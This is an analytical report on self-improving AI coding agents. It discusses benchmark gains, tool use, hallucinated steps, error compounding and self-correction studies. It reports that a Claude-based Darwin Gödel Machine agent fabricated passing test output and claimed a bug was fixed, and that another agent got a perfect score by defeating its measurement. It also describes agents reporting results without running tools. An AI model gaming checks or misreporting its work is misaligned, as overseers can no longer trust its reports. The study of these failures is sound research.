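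Two of the four benchmarks tested basic skills. In one, the agent had to edit files to match a later version of a project, and in the other it had to find where a project defined a given symbol, such as the name of a function. The third used 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that human reviewers had checked. The fourth, LiveCodeBench, consists of short puzzles like those in programming competitions. The table gives each version's score in percent, next to the change the agent made in that round.

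| Round | Change | File editing | Finding symbols | SWE-bench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting agent | 82 | 35 | 17 | 65 |
| 1 | Editor that chooses between editing methods | 87 | 32 | 14 | 62 |
| 2 | Quicker overwriting | 92 | 31 | 17 | 58 |
| 3 | Edits in the form of diffs (lists of changed lines) | 82 | 33 | 22 | 64 |
| 4 | Simpler tests for the diff checker | 88 | 31 | 38 | 54 |
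| 5 | Code summariser | 89 | 31 | 30 | 59 |
| 6 | Clean-up of the editor's input | 96 | 31 | 37 | 64 |
| 7 | Tracking of file changes to verify edits | 92 | 35 | 33 | 58 |
| 8 | Shorter diffs | 93 | 33 | 27 | 64 |
| 9 | Symbol locator | 88 | 40 | 47 | 61 |
| 10 | Special handling of file-editing tasks | 87 | 41 | 46 | 66 |
| 11 | Size threshold for large files | 89 | 43 | 44 | 70 |
| 12 | Symbol locator with a text search first | 91 | 38 | 44 | 64 |
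| 13 | Diffs with less surrounding code | 86 | 40 | 27 | 61 |
| 14 | Faster symbol locator | 94 | 34 | 53 | 67 |
| 15 | Not listed | 91 | 40 | 51 | 71 |

SICA's best-known result is its rise from 17% to 53% on SWE-bench, but the gains are hard to match to particular tools. The agent spent the first three rounds on editing, and the score rose only from 17% to 22%. It then jumped to 38% in round 4, when the listed change was to simplify some tests, which should have no effect on fixing bugs. There is better evidence that the symbol locator from round 9 helped. It parses Python code to find definitions, and the score for finding symbols rose along with the SWE-bench score and mostly stayed up.

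Averaging over several versions removes some of the noise. The first five versions solved 22% of the SWE-bench tasks on average, the next five 35% and the last six 44%, so the agent did improve on these tasks. But the 53% score probably overstates how well the agent would do on new tasks, because it is the highest of 16 scores and the same tasks were also used in choosing which versions to build on.

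The starting score was also unusually low for the model. According to *Raising the bar on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the same model solved 49% of the 500 tasks using a simple Anthropic scaffold with a prompt, a terminal tool and an editing tool. The comparison is loose because Anthropic let the model continue until it finished or filled its context window, while SICA had five minutes per task. Robeyns and colleagues say that the short time limit may have lowered the initial scores, and that much of the early improvement came from faster file editing and lower costs. Most of SICA's gain may therefore have come from catching up with what two hand-written tools would have given it.

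On other tasks the new tools made little difference. The LiveCodeBench score rose from 65% to 71%, after falling as low as 54%. These puzzles usually need only a single short program, so a better editor or symbol locator helps little. The score for finding symbols never got above 43%, which Robeyns and colleagues attributed to faulty test data, since some of the symbols came from external libraries that weren't installed.

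A separate run used questions from AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Over several rounds, the agent gave itself a symbolic calculator, a geometry specialist and routines for checking answers, but its accuracy barely changed. The starting agent averaged 76% across the two tests, while o3-mini on its own, at its highest effort setting, scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA, so the scaffold was already making the model slightly worse. In many cases, the main agent simply passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the crude reasoning aids the agent added may interrupt how a reasoning model has learned to think.

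The 15-round run cost about 7,000 dollars, or roughly 470 dollars per round. In the published log, writing and trying out the new tool cost only about 6 dollars, so nearly all of the money must have gone on benchmark runs. A bad idea therefore cost almost as much as a good one. Robeyns and colleagues struggled to get the agent to propose changes that were both new and feasible. Early ideas strongly influenced later ones, so a run that began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, often went on to produce variations on it. Even in the successful run, all 14 listed changes concern either file editing (ten) or finding code (four).

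### What coding agents start with now

Coding agents now come with the tools that SICA had to write for itself. According to *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Code has a terminal and separate tools for reading, searching, editing and writing files. In Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* tests, the standard scaffold provides a terminal and a text editor. The scaffold in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) includes fifteen tools, but a model typically uses only a terminal and an editor. Claude and Qwen models tend to use an editor that replaces an exact piece of text, while GPT models tend to use one that applies a list of changes.

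Newer models also perform much better with only a terminal, partly because their developers now train them for this kind of work. SWE-bench ranks models on a scaffold called mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code and no tools besides a terminal. *Live-SWE-agent* reports that on this scaffold, GPT-5 scored 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.6% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 11.0% with a terminal in 2024. That was on a different selection of tasks, but the difference in tasks can't account for a gap this large.

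More elaborate tools now seem to add little on these benchmarks. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* describes removing the advanced tools from the company's own coding agent. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept only the basic tools for running commands and for reading, writing and editing files, and its score "changed very little". Verdent, which has an interest in its tools being useful, argues that real software projects need more tools than the benchmark does.

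The choice of tools can still affect cost. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* compares agents with the usual set of tools, agents with only a terminal, and agents that can act only by running code. The code-only agents were cheaper in three of four comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only two.

### Were missing tools only a symptom?

The early agents may have needed better models rather than more tools. This would follow if a strong model can build whatever tools it lacks and a weak one can't make use of a tool-building loop. *Live-SWE-agent* offers some support for this view, since it found that stronger models gained more from writing their own tools. The table gives the share of the 50 tasks that five of the models solved.

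| Model | Terminal only | With self-made tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 44% | 14% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 60% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 76% |

GPT-5-Nano did not understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. The stronger models wrote sensible tools. One search tool skipped irrelevant folders and showed at most 20 matches, and an editing tool printed a warning when it couldn't find the text to replace. Another tool displayed library catalogue records in a readable form, which helped with one bug but little else.

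The 50-task test exaggerates the pattern, however. On all 500 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 4.8 points from its own tools instead of 14, GPT-5 gained 3.4 instead of 8, and GPT-5-Mini gained about 3 instead of losing 2. Only GPT-5-Nano was clearly too weak to benefit.

The evidence from 2024 fits the symptom theory less well. Sheng and Yang and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4, which could write a line editor when asked but solved far fewer bugs with only a terminal than with a ready-made interface. The model had the skill to build the missing tool but didn't make up for its absence while working on something else.

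Claude Sonnet 4.5 also needed prompting. It solved 62% of the 50 tasks without making tools, 64% when the initial prompt told it to make them, and 76% when the scaffold also prompted it after every step to consider whether a new tool would help. The added prompts hardly changed the average number of tools, which rose from 2.9 to 3.3 per task. A 12-point difference on 50 tasks may be partly luck, but it suggests that even a strong model builds better tools if the scaffold prompts it to consider them at the right moment.

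Missing tools did limit the models of 2024, but developers could easily fix this by writing an editor themselves. Adding tools could also improve an agent only so far. Once an agent can edit and search efficiently, a better editor mainly saves time and tokens. SICA's SWE-bench score was 47% in round 9 and 51% in round 15, and the known changes in between were all refinements of its editing and search tools.

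Newer models build tools far more readily, but mostly for the task at hand. *CUAWright* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on desktop computer tasks, and the agent saved at least one program of its own in 84.8% of them. In one task, it combined a folder of images into a single picture so it could search them all for medical records at once. Only 24.7% of the 776 program files it created appeared in more than one command.

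A self-improvement loop needs tools that remain available after the task ends, like the programs in Voyager's library. But according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent has to test and document each new tool and integrate it with the others, or the growing collection may make the agent more brittle.

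## Hallucinated steps

An agent with a capable model and good tools can still go wrong by acting on something the model made up. A language model produces likely text, and a likely function name or test result looks the same whether or not it is real. Someone reading a chat may notice the mistake, but an agent's scaffold puts the text into the next prompt, and the model carries on from there.

### What agents make up

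Some hallucinations are false facts, such as a wrong game rule or a wrong description of a file's contents, and they can occur even when the correct information is in the prompt. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which tests how well models detect hallucinations, has a category for agents that call the right tool but then misread, omit or distort the result.

A model may also invent the name of a function, a tool or a software package. Code that calls a missing function usually crashes, so these inventions tend to be noticed quickly. Impossible goals are harder to recognise, because failing at one looks much like failing at a difficult one.

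An agent may report an action it never took. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate business software, distinguishes describing an action that isn't in the record from claiming to have finished a task when the evidence shows otherwise. In a self-improvement loop, the most damaging case is an invented test run, because a real one might have exposed the agent's other mistakes.

The damage from a hallucinated test result depends on whether something other than the agent checks its work. In SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a separate program scores each new version on a benchmark, so an agent that falsely claims its code works still loses points when the code fails. If a system relies on the agent's own report to decide whether to keep a change, the invented result gets the change accepted.

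### Voyager and the copper sword

Several of these inventions appeared in Voyager, an early agent that Wang and colleagues built with three main parts. One prompt has GPT-4 propose the next task, based on what the agent owns, what is nearby, and which tasks it has completed or failed. Another has GPT-4 write a program for the task. The third part is a library, where the agent saves each working program under a description of what it does. Later prompts include the five most relevant programs, so new skills can call old ones.

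GPT-4 rarely gets a program right the first time, so the agent runs each attempt and adds the outcome to the next prompt. The outcome includes messages from the game (for example, that an item needs seven more iron ingots), errors from the program interpreter, and the result of a separate GPT-4 prompt that checks whether the task is complete. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

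Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. It made its first wooden tool after an average of 6 rounds, whereas Auto-GPT took 92. It was the only agent to make a diamond tool, which it did in one of three runs. The other agents were not very strong competition, since they were designed for text tasks and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them to Minecraft.

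The library also helped with new tasks in a new world. The table gives the average number of prompting rounds over three attempts at each task.

| New task | With the skill library | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (two of three attempts succeeded) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

Wang and colleagues list hallucinations among Voyager's limitations. The tasks it generated occasionally called for a copper sword or chestplate, neither of which existed in Minecraft at the time. The game had swords made of wood, stone, iron, gold and diamond, so a copper one fits the pattern. The programs it wrote tended to use cobblestone as fuel, although cobblestone doesn't burn in Minecraft, and sometimes called functions that hadn't been provided.

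The game or the interpreter exposed many of these mistakes. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a program to make an "acacia axe". The interpreter returned an error because no such item exists, and GPT-4 changed the program to make a wooden axe. Trying to make a copper sword is more wasteful, because no program can make one and the agent may use up all four rounds. Voyager can also return to failed tasks later, which is sensible when a task is difficult but wastes more rounds when it is impossible.

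### When the model writes the test results

This kind of feedback only works if the tool actually runs. Zhang and colleagues found that the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which powered most of their Darwin Gödel Machine, sometimes wrote out both the tool request and its result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. This tended to happen when the prompt contained a very long record of earlier tool calls and results.

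In their example, the agent was fixing a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. It wrote a command to run the tests and then, without running any, wrote output in which six tests passed in 0.001 seconds. It then explained what each test had checked, gave a reason for the very short running time, and declared the bug fixed.

In an experiment separate from their main search, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for a remedy. The scaffold put markers in the record whenever a tool really ran. The model wasn't supposed to write these markers, so one in its own text meant it was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. It could earn up to one point per task for avoiding hallucination and, if it succeeded, up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum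 of 2.

After 150 rounds, the best agent that had worked on the problem without gaming the measurement scored 1.67. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool calls, to make imitated calls easier to detect. They then tried various remedies, such as deleting an imitated call from the model's output if no tool had run. Another agent got a perfect score by defeating the measurement instead of solving the problem.

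The honest solution changed only the scaffold. The model could still invent a test result, but the scaffold could keep it out of the next prompt. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from only three tasks. The marker check would also miss an invented result in a different format, such as a plain statement that the tests pass. The score covered only tool use, so a higher score need not mean that the agent fixed more bugs.

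### How a false line becomes evidence

Removing the invented text helps because the model bases each step on whatever is in its prompt. It has no separate record of which earlier statements it checked and which it made up. If the prompt contains a report of six passing tests, real or invented, the model is likely to finish the task rather than run the tests again.

Scaffolds can label tool output to distinguish it from the model's own text, but labels don't fully protect against mistaking one for the other. The invented Django output had a label too, and an agent that summarizes its history may drop the labels. In a self-improvement loop, the false report can also persist after the task ends, and if the next round starts from the previous round's logs, the agent may build on a tool that never worked.

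Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how a false belief can spread through an agent's memory. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built an agent that uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to play the video game Pokémon Blue. Every 100 turns, the agent summarizes its recent actions. It also keeps a list of goals, and later prompts include both the summary and the goals.

At one point in Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, he wants an item called Tea instead. Gemini mixed up the versions and several times made it a goal to find the Tea, which doesn't exist in Blue. It spent many hours looking for the Tea or trying to give it to the guard.

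The report calls it "context poisoning" when false information about the game gets into several parts of the prompt, such as the goals and the summaries. These errors can take a very long time to undo, presumably because correcting one copy leaves the others in place. In one case, the agent planned to enter and leave a house, hoping that a guard would move.

As a safeguard, the scaffold had a second instance of Gemini review the play every 25 turns and try to point out hallucinations. But the second instance saw the same context as the first, and according to the report, it was a source of some of the fixations.

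In a second run, Zhang's agent was told to play as a complete newcomer and ignore anything it knew about the game. This prevented several of the earlier hallucinations, but it may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge in a few critical places.

### How errors add up

Even a low error rate becomes a problem over many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, then t steps all succeed with probability pᵗ. At 98% reliability per step, 50 steps all succeed about 36% of the time.

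Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Steps completed with a 50% success rate |
|---|---|
| 95% | 14 |
| 98% | 34 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 98% to 99% doubles the length of the tasks it can complete. The gain looks small on a test of those steps, which is the illusion the paper's title refers to.

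The formula assumes that reliability stays constant, that errors are independent, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Agents with real feedback can do better than this. Suppose an agent makes an error on 2% of steps but repairs a fraction r of its errors. Its effective reliability per step is then

1 − 0.02 × (1 − r)

An agent's chance of getting through 50 steps rises from 36% to 74% if it repairs 70% of its errors, and to about 90% if it repairs 90% of them.

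A repair rate of 70% is plausible for errors that produce a message. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo et al., 2026) examined recorded runs of SWE-agent for commands that failed because something they needed, such as a module, was missing. In 70% of 1,606 such episodes, the agent eventually ran the command correctly, after a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens. In the other 30%, it never tried the command again, carried on for a median of 18 steps and failed the task.

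Agents recover less often when nothing signals that something is wrong. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested agents with simulated tools for tasks such as checking the weather and managing a calendar. After the model wrote its first tool call, the test program replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent received the result for the wrong city. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the swap, the error rate rose from 52% to 75%.

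In some runs with a swap, every tool call went through without an error message. The agent failed 67% of the tasks in this group that it had solved without the swap. It was rare for agents to notice the odd result and repeat the call correctly. If an agent likewise repaired only a third of its errors, the formula would give it a 51% chance of completing 50 steps. This is a rough illustration, because the experiment measured whole tasks, not single steps.

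The assumption of independence also looks wrong. In the sample that Shan and colleagues studied, 7.9% of tool calls involved a hallucination, and the average run had about 27 calls. If hallucinations were independent, about 90% of runs of that length would contain at least one. Only 44% of runs did, and those runs averaged five each. Variation in run length explains part of the difference, but the hallucinations clearly come in clusters.

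Some clusters probably have a simple cause. For example, 101 runs produced 1,220 requests that didn't fit the tool's format, presumably because the model kept making the same formatting mistake. But an error could also make further errors more likely.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested this possibility with a simple task. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn it gets one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure must come from errors in carrying out the steps.

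All but the two smallest models in the first experiment were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the models became less reliable as they went along. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If it had stayed 99% reliable on every turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

There were two likely reasons. Models can lose accuracy as their input gets longer, whatever it contains, or they might be reacting to their own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

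Accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They argue that it happens because a language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. Larger models had the same problem. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a large Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion weights, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a history without errors, but got worse as the errors increased.

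Reasoning models did much better. These models write out intermediate steps before answering and get extra training that rewards correct results. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 however many of their earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. The training may make a model less likely to continue a pattern. The scaffold also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may have handled each turn independently. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it didn't refer to the earlier answers.

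Showing only the most recent turns helped models without this kind of reasoning. This is easy in a task where the latest total contains everything the model needs, but a coding agent that loses its recent history may also lose the record of which files it has changed.

The experiment is artificial, and the result for reasoning models covers only the Qwen3 family. To see whether something similar happens in practice, Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures on three agent benchmarks. They estimate that self-conditioning, or something like it, contributed to 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). The figures are rough because the researchers judged the cases by hand and included agents that kept repeating a mistake.

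Most of the early self-improving agents ran on GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lack the reasoning training of later models. The agents were probably vulnerable to self-conditioning, although these experiments used other models. If so, a long history of failed attempts would itself make an agent perform worse, because reading its logs to find out what went wrong would fill its prompt with examples of errors.

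### Invented software packages

Programs often depend on packages, collections of ready-made code that developers install by name from a public registry. A model that writes code may recommend a package that doesn't exist. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts a package as hallucinated if someone registered it after the model's training data ended, since the model could not have learned about it.

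*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that, on average, 24.7% of the Python packages that eight models recommended did not exist. The share fell to 11.5% when the models could use retrieved information. One small Qwen model, with about 1.5 billion weights, invented 48% of the packages it recommended (48,330 of 100,896).

These rates depend on what counts as a package. Some of the recommended names belong to Python's standard library, which comes with the language and isn't listed in the registry. Counting those names as invented would have raised the average from 24.7% to 32.3%.

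*Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found a higher rate for the language Go, where a package's name is usually a web address. More than half of the addresses the models gave on the code-sharing site GitHub were made up. The models often named a real website but got the rest of the address wrong. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) notes that earlier research found the rate depends on the model, its size and the programming language, so figures for small models don't reliably predict those for large ones.

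An agent that tries to install an invented package normally gets an error. But *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that attackers can collect the names that models often invent and register malicious packages under them. The installation then succeeds, so the agent has no error message to learn from. This is especially dangerous for a self-improving agent, because it may add the package to its own code and run it in every later round.

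*Importing Phantoms* also distinguishes between packages that a model invents by itself and packages that it uses because they were requested in the prompt. An agent that plans its own work can turn the first kind into the second. If its plan includes a nonexistent package, the next prompt will contain an instruction to write code with it.

### How common hallucinated steps still are

Shan and colleagues found at least one hallucinated tool call in 43.9% of 4,398 runs. The share was 46.6% for failed runs and 32.3% for runs that solved the problem. Most of the mistakes were about ordinary details, with 43% involving missing files or wrong locations and 42% involving missing Python modules, functions or similar names.

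The sample contains about four failed runs for every successful one, which raises the overall rate. The definition of hallucination is also broad. It covers any call that relies on a false assumption about the agent's surroundings, so an agent that guesses a file's location wrongly and corrects itself after an error counts as having hallucinated. The runs come from an existing public collection, so they don't show how the newest models perform.

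These mistakes are fairly easy to catch. StateMirror, the system the paper is named after, is an ordinary program that checks whether the files, modules and functions in a tool call exist before the call runs. Agents corrected over 95% of the hallucinated calls when it warned them. In a test on 79 tasks, it reduced running time by 15.8% and token use by 11.8%, but agents solved about as many tasks as before. This suggests that visible hallucinations mostly waste time and money. The lost time still matters to an agent like SICA, which has five minutes per problem.

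Invented tool results are a different problem, and their frequency varied widely between models. Gurram found that agents reported a result without having run any tool in none of the runs with GPT-4o, 38.5% of those with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% of those with Hermes 3, a small open model. These are minimum estimates, and the models are now old.

The scaffold caused much of the problem. It accepted a final answer even if the model had requested a tool in the same piece of text, and then ended the run without executing the request. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model ran no tool. One Qwen model ran tools in 61% of its runs with this scaffold, but in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls.

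Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, examined 322 hallucinated calls from ten models and found that requests for nonexistent tools were concentrated where the model could write its requests as unrestricted text. A stricter format can therefore prevent some of these requests without any change to the model.

A careless scoring method can hide hallucinated steps. Gurram scored the same 306 runs of Gemini 2.0 Flash in two ways. A simple word comparison with a reference text gave the model 63.4%. A stricter check, which looked at the tools the model had run and the results they had returned, gave it 5.6% and classified about half of its runs as fabricated. A self-improvement loop that used the word comparison as its utility function could have kept an agent that made up its results.

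## Models that cannot reliably check their own work

A self-improvement loop can still work when many proposed changes are bad, as long as its check rejects them. The easiest check is to have the model that wrote a change judge it, but the model is likely to make the same mistakes in judging as in writing. A model that has learned the wrong order for a Python function's arguments will write the call that way and then find nothing wrong with it on review.

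In the expected-gain formula, the check accepts good changes at rate s and bad ones at rate f. If the check can't tell them apart, s equals f and the formula becomes

expected gain per round = s × (p·g − q·h)

In the earlier example, a fifth of the proposals are good and add 5 points each, while half are bad and subtract 5 points each, so the bracket equals −1.5. Approving everything therefore loses 1.5 points per round, and approving half of the changes at random loses 0.75. A random check can slow the decline but can't reverse it.

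### Self-Refine and Reflexion

In March 2023, two papers reported large gains from letting a model criticise its own work. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the same model wrote a draft, commented on it and revised it, for up to four rounds. Each revision prompt included the earlier drafts and comments. The table shows the results for GPT-4.

| Task | First draft | After Self-Refine |
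|---|---|---|
| Dialogue responses | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Using up to 30 given concepts in a text | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Scores rose by about 20 points on average across all seven tasks and three models, but that average mixes different kinds of score. A dialogue score of 74.6 means that judges preferred the revised response in about three out of four head-to-head comparisons. In mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong, no model gained more than 0.2 points.

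Madaan and colleagues trace the mathematics result to the feedback step. ChatGPT commented "everything looks good" on 94% of its solutions, although only about 75% of them were correct. Even if all the other comments were about wrong solutions, the model must have approved at least three quarters of its wrong answers (f ≥ 0.76). When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to 5 points or more.

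In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) gave an agent several attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a short explanation of what went wrong, and the scaffold put the most recent explanations (usually one to three) into the next prompt. A separate evaluator, different for each type of task, decided whether an attempt had failed.

For ALFWorld's household tasks, the best evaluator was a handwritten rule that flagged an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 trials and outperformed an agent without explanations by 22 points. For HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, a program compared each answer with the correct one, and accuracy rose by 20 points.

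On programming tasks, the model wrote up to six tests for its own code and the scaffold ran them. GPT-4 solved 91.0% of the Python problems in the benchmark HumanEval this way, compared with 80.1% in a single attempt. On a similar benchmark, MBPP, the same method lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 77.1%.

Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the self-written tests. They report how many of the passing programs were wrong, whereas f is the share of wrong programs that pass. We can estimate f from their figures by assuming that the figures describe first attempts, about 80% of which were correct on both benchmarks.

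| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs among those that passed | 1.4% | 16.3% |
| Correct programs among those that failed | 40% | 59% |
| Estimated s (correct programs that pass) | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Estimated f (wrong programs that pass) | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Expected gain per round, with the earlier example values | +0.7 points | −0.8 points |

If the figures describe the final programs, f is about 0.14 and 0.52, which still means a gain on one benchmark and a loss on the other. So the same model, writing tests in the same way, judged its work well on one set of short Python problems and badly on another.

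Running tests also helped. On 50 hard programming problems in Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt, 68% with tests and written explanations, and 52% with explanations alone. Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when its program was already correct and kept making harmful edits. The drop from 60% to 52% is only four problems, so it may be partly chance.

### Self-correction without the right answer

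In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated this kind of experiment with and without access to the correct answers, called labels. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in its prompt, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the scaffold had the labels and stopped as soon as the model got the question right. In the other, the model had to decide without labels whether to keep its answer.

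The researchers used the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the multiple-choice questions of CommonSenseQA, and HotpotQA.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | With labels | Without labels, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
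| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | not tested | 90.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | not tested | 83.0% |
| Llama-2-70b, GSM8K | 62.0% | not tested | 36.5% |
| Llama-2-70b, CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | not tested | 36.5% |

The gains with labels come partly from the scaffold's design. It never lets the model revise a correct answer, so accuracy can't fall, and even blind guessing would raise it. On CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question, a program that replaced each of GPT-3.5's wrong answers with a random pick from the other four, and guessed once more if that was wrong too, would reach about 88%, compared with the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached.

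Without labels showing which answers were correct, every model scored lower on every benchmark after revising its answers. GPT-3.5 kept its original answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems, and when it did change one, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. In one example, it correctly calculated that if four yogurts cost 5 dollars, eating two a day for 30 days costs 75 dollars. When prompted to find problems with its answer, it wrote that it had made a mistake in the calculation.

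That prompt implies there is a problem to find, which may explain some of GPT-3.5's sharp drop on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often look relevant. More neutral prompts, tried on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, didn't improve accuracy either. GPT-4-Turbo's losses in the table are two or three questions out of 200 and could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models didn't benefit from reviewing their own reasoning, but how much it harmed them depended on the model and the prompt.

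Self-correction also uses more model calls than a single answer, so Huang and colleagues compared two other ways to use those calls. In one, three copies of GPT-3.5 debated by reading and criticising each other's answers. The other took a majority vote among independent answers. With one answer per question, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% on GSM8K.

| Answers generated per question | Majority vote | Debate |
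|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

With nine answers, voting led by 5.2 points, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance on 1,319 problems. Voting works even if the model can't recognise a right answer, as long as right answers are more common than any particular wrong one. This helps with maths problems, where independent attempts tend to go wrong in different ways. But voting is hard to use on changes to a scaffold, because two good rewrites of the same program rarely look alike.

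Some of Self-Refine's gain came from an unclear first prompt. In the task of writing text with up to 30 concepts, the prompt didn't clearly say that the text had to include all of them. When Huang and colleagues added this instruction, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts in one call, compared with the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported after self-correction. Self-correcting these better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

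### Where the gains came from

The three papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. On questions with a right answer, models improved mainly when the feedback came from a label, an executed test or a hand-written rule. Reflexion's self-written tests were a mixed case, since the model chose the expected results but an interpreter ran the code to check whether it produced them. When a model invents a test result, there is no external check at all.

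Self-Refine improved dialogue and writing without external feedback, and Huang and colleagues accept that models can judge some qualities of a text, such as whether it is inappropriate. Checking is easier than writing in these tasks. A model can look for a missing word or a rude phrase in a finished draft, but a wrong step in a calculation may look just like a right one.

When a model reviews a change to an agent's scaffold, it can see from the code whether a new tool has a clear description, but not whether the tool will help the agent solve more problems.

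### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Loops with an outside scorer did much better in the same years. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, which paired a language model with a program that scored the model's suggestions. FunSearch isn't a self-improving agent, because it improves only the solution and leaves the model and the scaffold unchanged. But it shows that a loop with a modest model can do well when the check is good. The model was Codey, a code-writing version of Google's PaLM 2, which the researchers chose for its speed over slower models that write better code.

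The researchers supply an evaluation program and a skeleton solution with one function left open. In each round, FunSearch takes two earlier versions of that function from its archive, sorts them by score and prompts the model for the next version. The evaluator runs the result and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or produces invalid output. Otherwise, FunSearch adds it to the archive with its score. The archive is divided into separate groups of programs. Every four hours, FunSearch replaces the worst half of the groups with copies of good programs from the others.

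FunSearch's best-known result is a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. A cap set in eight dimensions is a set of points chosen from a grid of 3⁸ = 6,561 with no three on a line. There are far too many possible sets to search them all, but checking one is easy. Any two points have exactly one third point that would complete their line, so a program can verify a set of 512 points by going through its 130,816 pairs.

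Only four of 140 runs found it, and each experiment used around a million samples from the model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". In the formula, p was tiny, but f was practically zero. Bad suggestions used computing time but did no other damage, so the loop could keep running until a good one appeared.

FunSearch also produced rules for packing items into as few bins as possible when they arrive one at a time. The standard "best fit" rule puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room. On the smallest of four test sets, best fit used 5.81% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 5.30% more. On the largest, the figures were 4.94% and 2.47%. FunSearch had developed its rule only on problems of the smallest size, so the gain carried over to larger problems it wasn't tuned on.

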